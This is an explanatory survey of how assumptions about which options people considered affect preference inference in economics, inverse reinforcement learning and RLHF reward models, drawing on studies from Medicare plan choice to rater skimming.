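The Medicare study has no known truth to compare with, but it shows how much can depend on the assumption about consideration. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl studied 79,286 people choosing prescription drug insurance in 2008 and 2009, about 94% of whom kept their plan from the year before. They used the combined version of their model to predict the effects of a proposed policy, then untried, that would automatically move people to the cheapest plan but let them switch back.

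The full-consideration model assumes that people consider every plan every year, so it explains why so many keep their plan entirely by the burden of switching. It estimates this burden at $1,224, almost three times the average annual premium of $415. It therefore predicts that everyone would immediately return to their old plan and the policy would have no effect.

The limited-consideration model estimates that only 15% of people look beyond their current plan in a given year, and that switching costs are $287. It predicts that 96% of people moved to the cheaper plan would stay in it, mostly because they wouldn't look at the alternatives.

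These opposite predictions depend on what the burden is. In both models, it is the trouble of getting used to a new plan, which people can avoid by going back to the old one. If it were the trouble of filling in forms, even people who considered every plan might stay in the one the policy put them in. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl checked this using low-income members whom the program had assigned to plans at random. When these people lost their subsidy, they returned to their original plans unusually often, which suggests that the forms are not much of an obstacle.

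In the limited-consideration model, moving everyone would gain them an average of only $46. If the change prompted everyone to start comparing plans, they would instead lose an average of $25, because many would pick worse ones. Moving only the 24% of people whose savings exceed the burden of changing would gain them $479 each.

The members also appeared to like risk when the model assumed full consideration, but to avoid it when the model assumed limited consideration. In the car insurance data, assuming full consideration had the opposite effect, making people seem more averse to risk than they were.

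People seem to neglect attributes here too. A dollar spent on premiums is worth the same as one spent at the pharmacy, but in the full-consideration model, people gave premiums about three times as much weight. Allowing for limited consideration widened the gap. Pharmacy costs affected which plans people considered, but had almost no effect on which of those they chose. Some people may not have known what their costs would be. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl don't interpret this as a real preference, and they count both kinds of dollar equally when they calculate benefits. A reward model fitted to the same choices without this correction would recommend plans with low premiums even when the pharmacy bills were large.

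The Medicare data can't establish that $287 is closer to the truth than $1,224. Premiums of people's current plans affected switching almost three times as strongly as premiums of rival plans. This fits inattention, but Bhattacharya and Martin showed that it could also reflect income effects. The field study adds a case where inattention arose by itself, in a decision where the assumption about it changes which policy looks best. It also provides a prediction that could be tested by moving a random group of members to cheaper plans and counting how many go back.

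## How does inverse reinforcement learning treat options the person never considered?

Standard IRL treats options the person never considered as options they turned down. It compares what someone did with everything they could have done, so a road a driver has never heard of counts as one they decided against. A few recent methods also model attention, but they need other information to do so, such as what the person wants or which parts of a task they were thinking about.

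### From actions to a reward

IRL describes a task as a set of states and actions. For someone driving home, each junction is a state and each turn is an action. A sequence of states and actions, such as one whole drive, is a trajectory. The algorithm is given where each turn leads and which turns the driver takes. It then searches for a reward function under which those turns are the best, or close to the best.

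A dull road may lead somewhere pleasant, so IRL judges a turn by its later rewards as well as its immediate one. It uses Q*(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s plus all the later rewards, assuming that the person acts as well as possible from then on. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) deals with people who never make mistakes, and describes all the rewards under which the observed action has the highest Q* in every state.

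Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), allow for mistakes by making better actions more likely rather than certain:

P(a | s) = exp(α · Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(α · Q*(s, b)), where the sum runs over every action b possible in state s.

This is Boltzmann-rational choice again, with α in place of β. The learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function. After each observed action, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of that action under that candidate, then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1.

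Suppose a driver always turns left onto the main road instead of right into a lane. The learner begins with two equally likely candidates: turning into the lane is worth 1 unit more to the driver than staying on the main road, or 1 unit less. With α = 1, each left turn has a 27% chance under the first candidate and a 73% chance under the second. After three left turns, the second candidate's probability rises to 95%. But if the driver doesn't know that the lane leads home, they would turn left under either candidate, so the probability should still be 50%.

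This calculation assumes full consideration in two ways. The sum includes every possible action, whether or not the person thought of it. Q* is also calculated assuming the best possible continuation after each action, so a driver who thought of the lane but skipped it because they knew only a slow way home from it would appear to have rejected the fast way.

Many later methods apply the logit formula to whole trajectories instead of single actions. When a person gives a demonstration, Jeon and colleagues assume the person chose from every trajectory they could have shown. Ten junctions with three exits each allow 59,049 routes, so programs often estimate the formula's sum over routes, for example from a sample. The sample represents all possible routes rather than the few the driver had in mind. This matches the full-consideration assumption in economics, with routes in place of products.

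### One formula for every kind of feedback

People also guide robots in other ways, which Jeon and colleagues fit into the same formula with a framework called reward-rational implicit choice. An engineer who uses it specifies the options the person was choosing from and a "grounding" that translates each option into robot behavior, because a reward function can't score a button press. When someone switches a robot off, for example, the options are switching it off, which means the robot stays where it is, and doing nothing, which means it carries on. The robot can infer that staying put is better than what it was about to do.

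The table lists the sets that Jeon and colleagues propose, with an example of how each might differ from what the person really considered.

| What the person does | Assumed set | How the person's own set might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory they could have shown | They don't know some of the routes |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push they could have given | They think only of the part nearest to them |
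| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | They also thought of pushing it aside |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction that suits the task | They don't know that some would work |
| Rewards or punishes the robot | Reward or punishment | They also thought of showing it a better way |
| Leaves a room in a certain state | Every state the room could be in | They never thought about the carpet |
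| Writes a reward function | Every reward function they might have written | Some of these never occurred to them |

Much of the information in a choice comes from the options the person didn't take. Jeon and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a robot not to go into the water. A robot that never moved would obey, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay still. This inference is sound as long as the speaker could easily have thought of that instruction, which is plausible here.

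They also propose treating the kind of feedback a person gives as itself a choice. Someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it or speak to it, which suggests switching it off was the more fitting response. This inference is riskier, because many users won't know everything a robot can respond to.

The framework requires the engineer to write down the set, so other people can check it. But it gives no method for finding out what the person considered.

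### Many rewards for one behavior

Even if a person considers everything and never makes a mistake, their behavior isn't enough to determine what they want. In an example from Ramachandran and Amir, someone keeps returning to a state from which their next move leads at random to one of three places, so any of the three could be the one they want to reach.

One response is to keep every reward that fits. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this "feasible reward set". Leaving out their notation for time steps, a reward belongs to the set if it has the form

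r(s, a) = V(s) − V(s′) − A(s, a).

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, and V(s′) is the average value of the state that comes next. A(s, a) is zero for actions the person takes, and zero or more for all others. Apart from limits on the size of the rewards, V can be anything, which is why so many rewards fit.

More varied observations can reduce this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies people whose choices include a certain kind of randomness, much like logit choice. It shows that an observer can recover the reward, apart from a constant, by watching the same person in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience.

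Keeping every feasible reward leaves a wide range of possibilities for how much someone values things, but it rules out the possibility that they overlooked something better. Because A can't be negative, no reward in the set makes an action the person never takes better than the ones they do take. If the driver would prefer the lane but has never noticed it, their real reward function isn't in the set.

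Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) loosen this requirement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They observe several people and require only that each person's behavior falls short of the best by no more than a stated amount, ε. If the lane is worth 1 unit more than the main road, a driver who never uses it falls short by 1 unit. The driver's real reward therefore stays in the set if ε is at least 1, but is excluded if ε is zero.

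The learner then keeps only the rewards that satisfy the condition for everyone. Adding a person never enlarges this set, and Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set if the person does enough that nobody had done before and has a small enough ε. They also construct cases where the error of two standard methods stays fixed while the error of their own method becomes arbitrarily small.

This approach needs no theory of attention, since it doesn't matter why someone fell short. Like the attention floor in economics, it assumes a limit on how badly a person could have chosen. But the behavior doesn't reveal ε, so someone has to supply it. The guarantees hold only if the stated limits are at least as large as people's actual shortfalls, and large limits rule out few rewards. The method also assumes that everyone has the same goals, so a neighbor who uses the lane helps only if the neighbor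 wants the same things from a drive.

### When the way of deciding is unknown

The problem is deeper if the learner doesn't know how the person turns their wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this step a "planner", which includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and oversights. They ask whether someone who could predict the person's action in every state could work out both the planner and the reward.

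The answer is no, because for any behavior and any reward function there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann give three simple explanations that fit any behavior:

| How the person decides | What they want |
|---|---|
| They do the same things whatever they want | Nothing, since every reward is zero |
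| They take the action with the highest immediate reward | Exactly what they do: 1 for each action they take, 0 for any other |
| They take the action with the lowest immediate reward | The opposite of what they do: −1 for each action they take, 0 for any other |

Any sensible explanation of someone's behavior also has a reversed version, which flips both the reward and the planner and so predicts the same behavior. If the original explanation is that the person is good at getting what they want, the reversed one is that they want the opposite and are very bad at getting it. Watching the person in more environments can resolve the ordinary ambiguity of IRL, but not this one.

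Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The three explanations in the table are very simple by this measure, because a few extra lines of code can build each of them from a description of the behavior. A realistic explanation has to be longer, since it must record how strong each bias is and when it applies. This is an informal argument rather than a theorem, and program length depends on the programming language. But the mirror image of any explanation is about as simple as the original, and that alone means we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from the opposite.

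This closely resembles the negative result in economics, where any ranking fits any choices because the person may have noticed only what they took. Someone who noticed only those options would do the same things whatever they wanted, as in the first row of the table. The economics result covers a narrower range of planners, since it assumes that people choose the best of what they consider, which rules out people who seek the worst. Every ranking still fits, so assuming that people choose rationally among the options they notice is not enough to recover their preferences.

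Economists make progress by assuming that what people consider on one menu is related to what they consider on another. The same assumption could work for the driver. Suppose the council closes the lane, which the driver has never used, and the driver switches from the main road to the ring road. If their attention to routes works like an attention filter, they must have considered the lane and preferred the main road to it. Without an assumption about attention, the switch wouldn't reveal that preference.

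Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative". They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, which suggests that they share some assumptions. An attention filter is a fairly modest assumption to add, and it can be contradicted by some patterns of choice, unlike a planner that can be anything.

### A driver who overlooks the ice

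Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, describe IRL as one case of the broader task of inferring how someone decides. The analyst fixes some parts of the explanation and learns the rest. In standard IRL, the analyst assumes a planner that is ideal or nearly so, and learns the reward. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, instead take the reward as known and learn what the person pays attention to.

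Their model builds on research suggesting that people plan with a simplified picture of the world. The driver picks a set C of objects to attend to, such as two nearby cars, and plans as if nothing else were there. The chance of picking C grows exponentially with

(the real payoff from a plan based on C) − (the number of objects in C) + (the driver's bias toward C).

The bias term covers habits. Someone used to driving in North Dakota may look out for ice, while someone from southern California may ignore it. The chance of seeing a particular drive is then

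P(drive) = Σ P(drive | C) · P(C), where the sum runs over every set C the driver might attend to.

This has the same structure as Manski's formula, with objects in place of options. The difference matters because a driver who overlooks a route never takes it, while one who overlooks ice on a route may take it too often.

Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method on simulated drivers in a small grid. Drivers gained 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a cone. Ice carried no penalty itself, but it gave the car a 40% chance of slipping sideways. The method used 125 drives by each of 1,000 drivers. It recovered their biases about ice and cones well, but their biases about parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers tended to attend to the parked cars that mattered whatever their bias, so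 the bias had little effect on their driving.

They then tried ordinary IRL on a driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave it the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, add a separate bonus for ice between cones, and adjust how random the driver was and how much the driver cared about the future. No fitted version reproduced the driving. The real driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the best-fitting model crossed one and mostly avoided the other, drove more erratically, and sometimes missed the goal.

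The test allowed only two kinds of bonus, so some other reward function might still fit. One with a separate score for every move on every square could probably imitate the driver, much like the second explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's table. But it would describe only the driver's habits on that stretch of road, so it would be little use for predicting what they would do or want elsewhere.

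The last experiment used ten real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The other cars followed their recorded paths. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers, each of whom attended to only one other vehicle at a time, and gave the method 80 short drives (about 12 minutes in total) from each driver. The method reliably recovered three kinds of bias, including a tendency to watch cars on a collision course.

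The simulated drivers chose what to attend to by the same rule that the method assumed, and they never changed their focus during a drive. The results therefore show that the calculation works in realistic traffic, but not that it describes real people. The method was also given the true reward each time, so it could help a car predict what a distracted driver will do, but it doesn't yet show what anyone wants. Banerjee and colleagues leave learning the reward and the driver's focus together to future work, which would bring back the problem of separating the reward from the planner. One possible approach is to learn people's habits of attention where their goals are obvious, such as avoiding a crash, and assume that the same habits apply elsewhere.

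### Asking for the missing demonstration

A robot can also ask the person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and it sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it.

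Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own attention weight:

P(trajectory) is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ), where the sum runs over the features.

Here φᵢ measures feature i, such as distance from the laptop, along the trajectory. θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much they attend to it. Behavior depends only on the product θᵢβᵢ, so a person who doesn't care looks the same as one who isn't paying attention. The same ambiguity arose in Conlon's experiment with coins and colored boxes.

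The method looks for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next. It compares this variation with the variation in simulated demonstrations where the feature did or didn't matter, and picks the set of features that the person most likely neglected. A language model first removes features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then says, for instance, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives the named feature a high attention weight and the others a low one, and it does the opposite for the original demonstrations.

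In simulations with four relevant features, the demonstrator ignored one or two of them in the first ten demonstrations and then provided as many as five more demonstrations. When the demonstrator had ignored one feature, the robot learned a better reward from targeted requests than from requests about random features. When the demonstrator had ignored two, the size of this advantage depended on which two.

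Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm. The robot named the neglected feature, showed what it had learned so far, or only asked for more demonstrations. On a scale where the worst and best trajectories are 1 apart, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned and by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations.

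Most of this difference came from how the robot used the demonstrations. It applied the attention weights only when it had named a feature, because it otherwise had no reason to believe the person was thinking about a particular one. Without those weights, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The request still changed what people did, since they mostly reported focusing on the named feature and let the others vary more. But it helped mainly because the robot no longer had to guess what they were attending to.

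The experiment doesn't settle the original question about the laptop. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could find neglected features in real people's demonstrations. Merker and colleagues had also told everyone to care about all four features, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop. A person who doesn't care might still steer around it after the robot mentions it, and the robot would learn a preference that it had created by mentioning the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters at all.

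## Is it safer to assume that people considered too many options or too few?

It is usually safer to assume too few options, as long as the person considered every option on the shorter list. As with lists of past choices, leaving out an option they considered mostly loses information, while adding one they never noticed can reverse the estimated preference. However, two robotics papers give opposite advice about which way to err, and they disagree about which error makes a robot overconfident.

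### Peanuts and lava

Freedman and colleagues begin with a supermarket that stocks two packets of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging. The other looks dull, costs less and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues classify mismatches between the options a robot assumes a person considered and those the person actually considered. They sort them by how the two sets relate and by whether the person considered the best option in either set. This gives five classes, with one combination ruled out because an assumed set that is too small can't contain a better option that the person missed. They leave out cases where the person picks something outside the assumed set, because the robot would then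 know its set was wrong and could fall back on safe behavior.

The tests of each class used grids of 20 by 20 squares, some containing lava. A path started in one corner and could last up to 35 steps. Reaching the goal in the opposite corner was worth 2 points, and lava and each extra step also changed the score. The robot was given the goal's value but had to learn the other two. A simulated person showed it the best path in their set, and the robot updated its beliefs with the logit formula, once using the person's real set and once using a wrong one. The regret is how much true reward the robot lost by acting on the beliefs it learned from the wrong set instead of those from the real one. It is negative when the wrong set happened to lead to better behavior.

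The table shows the results for 24 cases per class, made up of six random pairs of sets on each of four grids.

| Assumed set | Did the person consider the best option? | Mean regret | Usual effect on the robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 | Too high |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 | Too low |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | about 0 | Too high |
| Too large | No | 0.23 | Too low |
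| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 | No clear pattern |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did. The average of 2.06 in this class comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. The standard error is about 1.3, so the average is imprecise, but there is a clear reason why this class can produce such high regret.

### How a robot learns the opposite

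A person's choice is most misleading when it is the worst option in the assumed set. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, a person who dislikes both lava and long journeys considers only two paths, both bad, and shows the robot the one with slightly less lava.

Suppose the assumed set contains both of these paths and a few shorter ones. The robot correctly infers that the person dislikes lava, because they avoided the path with more of it, but wrongly infers that they like long journeys. If the assumed set leaves out the path they rejected, the path they showed may be the longest in the set and have the most lava, in which case the robot infers that they like both lava and long journeys.

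If someone considers at least two options and picks the best one, their choice can't be the worst option in any set that contains everything they considered. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring toward a large assumed set. But the shopper in their opening example considers only one packet of peanuts, so this guarantee doesn't apply.

It also helped little in their one test of a realistic bias. In everyday speech a "goal" is where something ends, so the simulated person considered only paths that finished at the goal. The robot's set had one extra path, which avoided the lava. The person had not considered that path, so they showed a long one through lava, and the robot treated this as a deliberate choice. The resulting regret was 0.67.

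### When the errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues also prove that choosing the wrong set can be harmless on average. Write R(X, c) for the true reward the robot earns if it assumes set X after seeing the person choose c. If the person's real set is X and the robot assumes Y, the regret is

R(X, c) − R(Y, c).

If the real set is Y and the robot assumes X, the regret is R(Y, c) − R(X, c). Swapping the two sets flips the sign, so the average regret is zero if every pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. This explains why the first two rows of the table mirror each other.

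The proof requires the person to choose the same option from either set. That holds when both sets contain the best option, but it can fail when the person has overlooked a better option, which is the case that matters most here. Real errors are also unlikely to be symmetric, since engineers who list everything a person could do will tend to assume too many options.

Given the theorem, the −0.04 is also weak evidence that large sets help. Its standard error is about 0.1, and the small benefit is matched by an equal harm from sets that are too small.

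### Coffee and a joystick

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, argue for a smaller assumed set. They describe someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm is hard to control, and the best this person can do is avoid turning the cup right over. If the robot assumes the person could have given any demonstration, it learns to spill coffee.

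Suppose the person can't avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee, and the robot starts by treating it as equally likely that they want to spill coffee or keep it in the cup. Spilling the whole cup is worth 1 unit if they want to spill and −1 unit if they don't, and the value of a smaller spill is proportional to its size. Take β = 5. If the assumed set runs evenly from spilling nothing to spilling everything, then after a demonstration that spills 75%, the robot assigns a 92% probability to the person wanting to spill coffee. If the set contains only spilling 75% and spilling everything, the same demonstration leads the robot to assign a 78% probability to the person wanting to keep the coffee in the cup.

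The larger set in this example contains everything the person could do, including something worse than what they showed. This gives the protection that Freedman and colleagues describe, but the robot still learns the opposite of the truth. A choice that isn't the worst in the set can still mislead the robot if most of the alternatives look better.

This person lacks skill rather than attention, but that makes no difference to the logit formula.

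Jonnavittula and Losey prove four results. Three of them concern a person who always picks the best option in their set:

- A robot that assumes too many options becomes too confident, and one that assumes too few stays too cautious.
- At worst, a robot that assumes too many becomes certain of the wrong reward.
- At worst, a robot that assumes too few learns nothing. If the set contains only the demonstration, that demonstration is the best option under every reward.

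The fourth result concerns a robot that waits for people to show it everything they can do. People mostly demonstrate what they want, so this can take a very long time. If someone can give n different demonstrations, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the chance that their worst one appears among N demonstrations is at most

1 − [(n − 2 + exp(β)) / (n − 1 + exp(β))]ᴺ.

If a person can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and β = 5, the chance of seeing them turn it over is at most 29%, even after 50 demonstrations.

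### Generating simpler alternatives

Instead of waiting, Jonnavittula and Losey's robot invents alternatives that resemble each demonstration but would have taken less care. One method adds small random bends to the path, as if the person's hand had slipped. Another looks for joystick commands that minimize

(distance from the real path)² + λ · (total joystick input)²,

where a larger λ favors a simpler path over a similar one. A third penalizes changes in the commands, so it finds roughly what would have happened if the person had held the joystick steady. The robot then uses only the demonstrations and these alternatives in the logit formula. A careless version of the coffee demonstration would spill more, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

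The method was tested in four tasks with simulated people who had built-in limits. In one, the person could see only nearby lava, and in another, they had to get three race cars through a course while steering only one at a time. The method used their imperfect demonstrations to identify what they wanted. A robot that assumed every demonstration was possible was too confident compared with one that knew the person's real set, and the robots that assumed small sets were too cautious.

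They also asked ten students to teach a real robot arm to put trash in a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker, and carry coffee. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task. The robot learned a more accurate reward from the generated alternatives than from assuming every demonstration was possible, and it then performed the tasks better. Using only the randomly bent paths helped less. The students also preferred the full method.

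But Jonnavittula and Losey set up the controls so that nobody could demonstrate the task properly, which is when large sets are most likely to fail. The study doesn't measure the harm a small set can do when people can show exactly what they want. For example, if someone deliberately carries a cup at a slight tilt, a robot that assumes a small set might straighten it.

Building the list from the demonstration also violates McFadden's condition that the list be equally likely whichever of its options the person chose. The method that Crawford and colleagues had to correct had a similar problem. If the person had demonstrated the simpler path, the robot would have simplified that path instead and produced a different list. With McFadden's correction, the demonstration would have a probability of 100% under every reward, so the robot would learn nothing from it.

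Learning from these alternatives therefore depends on a separate assumption, that people put effort into the things they care about. This is plausible for a beginner struggling to keep a cup level. But random bends make almost any path jerkier, so a robot that uses them to create alternatives could infer that people like smooth paths even if they don't care about smoothness. And if someone takes an unnecessary detour out of habit, they may prefer the simpler alternative.

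### Why the papers disagree about confidence

Freedman and colleagues found that robots tended to be underconfident when they assumed too large a set of options, but Jonnavittula and Losey proved that such robots are overconfident. The results differ mainly because the proof assumes perfectly rational choice, while the robots in Freedman and colleagues' paper allowed for people's mistakes.

If a person never makes mistakes, each candidate reward either fits their choice or doesn't. Adding an option to the assumed set can rule out a reward that used to fit, but it can't bring one back. The robot therefore ends up with the same candidates or fewer, and usually becomes more certain. (Even this requires the candidates to start out about equally likely, because ruling out a strong favorite can leave the robot less certain than before.)

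If the person sometimes makes mistakes, adding an option makes their choice less likely under every reward. The robot's belief depends on which probability falls more. Suppose there are two equally likely rewards and three options:

| Option | Value under the first reward | Value under the second reward |
|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 1 |
| e | 2 | −10 |

The person chooses c, and β = 1. If the assumed set is c and d, the chance of this choice is 73% under the first reward and 27% under the second, so the robot's belief in the first reward is 73%. Adding e cuts the chance of choosing c to 24% under the first reward, because e is better than c. Under the second reward, e is so bad that the chance stays at 27%. The larger set therefore lowers the robot's belief in the first reward to 48%.

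If the person did consider e, 48% is the right answer. If they never noticed it, the robot has thrown away good evidence.

Adding a third reward, under which c is worth 1 and d and e are worth 0, shows how the perfectly rational case differs. If the person is perfectly rational and the set contains only c and d, the first and third rewards both fit the choice, so each has a probability of 50%. If the set also contains e, only the third reward fits, and the robot is certain of it. With β = 1, including e raises the probability of the third reward only from 42% to 53%.

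But noise doesn't always reverse the result. The simulated people in Jonnavittula and Losey's tests also made mistakes, and the robot with the largest set was still overconfident. The effect depends on which options the robot adds. If e were worth −10 under the first reward and 2 under the second, adding it in the two-reward example would raise belief in the first reward from 73% to 89%. So once people can make mistakes, we can't tell from the size of a set whether the robot will be too confident.

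Low confidence doesn't guarantee safety either. In the test with the misunderstood goal, the robot was less confident than it should have been, but it still acted on its average belief and lost 0.67.

### What matters more than size

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Freedman and colleagues recommend a large set mainly because it is less likely to leave out something the person considered while also including something they missed. A small set also avoids making both errors if it contains only options the person considered. The person's choice is then the best option in the set, or close to the best if they make mistakes. In Freedman and colleagues' results, sets that were too small had a mean regret of only 0.04.

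The best argument for assuming a large set is that it is hard to know what a person considered. A complete list of feasible options certainly includes everything they considered, while a shorter list may include options they missed and leave out ones they weighed. But people's choices can show that a set is too small, because someone may eventually pick an option outside it. No choice can fall outside a complete list, so the robot gets no such warning when it assumes people considered too many options.

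Simulations from economics suggest that wrongly including an option does more harm when the option is much better than the others. Crawford and colleagues simulated people choosing among five options, where 10% of the people lacked their favorite but the analyst assumed they had it. The estimated weight on an attribute was 17% too small when the favorite was only slightly better than the next option, and 37% too small when it was much better. Li, Adamowicz and Swait (2015), in *The effect of choice set misspecification on welfare measures*, simulated people who ruled out options that failed a cutoff. Models that omitted this step, or specified it incorrectly, underestimated the benefits to people by 30 to 50%.

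### Later tests

More recent studies address the question only indirectly. The driver who ignored ice in Banerjee and colleagues' study and the people who taught a robot arm in Merker and colleagues' study overlooked parts of a task rather than whole options. Neither study compares assuming a large consideration set with assuming a small one.

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) also deals with imperfect demonstrations. For each action a person shows, the robot considers every action within a distance Δ that the person might have meant, then looks for a consistent way of acting within those limits. If Δ is zero, the robot copies the person's mistakes, and if Δ is very large, it can ignore the demonstrations and do the same thing everywhere. Intermediate values worked best. Sagheb and Losey recommend 0.2 to 0.5 when actions are scaled to a maximum size of 1, with higher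 values for beginners. In tests that included air hockey and demonstrations from 20 people, the method generally learned better than existing ones.

However, the alternatives here are things the person may have been trying to do, whereas those in the logit formula are things the person turned down. A larger set gives this robot more freedom to depart from the demonstration. The robot also learns how to act without inferring a reward. The result supports making allowances for beginners, but it doesn't show how many rejected options to assume.

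Assuming too few options can also reverse the sign of an estimated preference. *The Choice Set Matters* (Campbell, 2026) used data on 24 breakfast cereals in 94 markets to simulate shoppers who care less about price when their incomes are higher. In the richer half of the markets, Campbell added a specialty store that sold sweeter versions of every cereal. The simulated analyst knew only about the regular store and treated anyone who bought from the specialty store as having bought nothing. The estimated effect of income on price sensitivity changed from +13.96 to −2.36, so richer shoppers appeared to care more about price. With both stores included, the analyst recovered the true value.

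Campbell proves that leaving out products does not cause this damage in a simple logit model with a separate constant for each market, if the model is correct and everyone has the same tastes. The cereal estimates didn't include these constants, and the shoppers' tastes varied with income. So a short list can be safe for one person whose choices fit the logit formula, but it can give misleading results in a reward model that pools many people's choices, especially if the omitted options depend on the person.

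An analyst doesn't always have to commit to one set. Lu (2022), in *Estimating multinomial choice models with unobserved choice sets*, assumes only that the real set lies between a smallest and a largest possible set. Adding options can't make people choose an existing option more often, so these two sets limit the choice probabilities, which in turn limit what the preferences could be.

For the person who always considers A and sometimes B, the smallest possible set is A alone and the largest is both. Always assuming both gives an estimate of −1.27 for B's value relative to A, so this is only the lower end of a range that includes the true value of +1. If we also knew that the person considers B at least a quarter of the time, the range would run from −1.27 to +1.97. That includes zero, so we still couldn't say which option they prefer.

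## Does asking people to compare options remove the problem?

Asking people to compare options removes part of the problem. A developer who shows someone two options and asks which is better no longer has to guess what the person was choosing between. But the developer still doesn't know how much of each option the person took in, and gets no judgments about options that weren't shown.

Asking the person to compare options A and B helps a lot. Their everyday choices couldn't show which one they prefer, but if they see and weigh both, the estimate of B's value relative to A is the correct +1.

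### From votes to a trained model

For two answers to the same question, the Bradley-Terry formula is

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A)))).

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to fit it. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the model to make the recorded votes as likely as possible. This means maximizing

Σ log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer), where the sum runs over all the comparisons.

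Each vote raises the chosen option's score relative to the other's, and less likely votes have a larger effect. If the model gives B a 73% chance of winning, a vote for B widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 0.27, and a vote for A narrows it in proportion to 0.73. When 73 out of 100 people choose B, these changes cancel out at a gap of about 1.

The scores have no natural zero, so the winning answer could still be bad, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

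Developers then train a language model to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behavior. If π₀(y) is the chance that the original model gives answer y, Zeng and colleagues show that the ideal trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / k),

where k is the strength of the pull toward the original behavior. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 1 unit higher. With k = 1, the trained model gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. With k = 0.1, it gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time, so a modest error in the scores can become a fixed habit.

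Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the votes, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO usually relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so the gaps below affect it too.

### How much of an answer do raters read?

Raters, the people who compare answers for developers, often skip parts of them. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) measured this by blurring the text of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The study had 300 raters, with three judging each pair. They paused on about 55% of the words. The remaining 45% overstates the skipping, since readers naturally pass over words like "a" and "the". But the skipped words clustered near the ends of answers, and raters skipped more words in the answer they rejected (22 on average)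 than in the one they chose (16), so many had apparently made up their minds partway through.

Raters who covered fewer words didn't disagree with each other more often. This is only mildly reassuring, because raters who all stop after the first paragraph may still agree about what they read.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams and mouse movements to track 59 people as they questioned chatbots and judged the answers. People again paid attention mostly to the early text. Some barely read the answers, even though Chang and colleagues had already removed 24 other workers after checking their reading data and written summaries.

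Skimming can reverse the inferred preference even when both options are on the screen. Suppose answer B has a weaker opening than answer A, but its ending makes it 1 unit better overall. To someone who reads only the openings, A looks 1 unit better. People who finish both answers choose B 73% of the time, and people who read only the openings choose it 27% of the time. If 30% of raters read to the end, B gets 41% of the votes, and the estimate of B's advantage is −0.37 instead of 1. The estimate has the correct sign only if more than half of the raters read to the end.

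Inattention can bias a rater's votes as well as add noise to them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) represents a rater's effort by the number β in the logit formula, so less effort brings every vote closer to a coin flip. This describes raters who click at random but not those who skim, because skimming favors answers with good openings.

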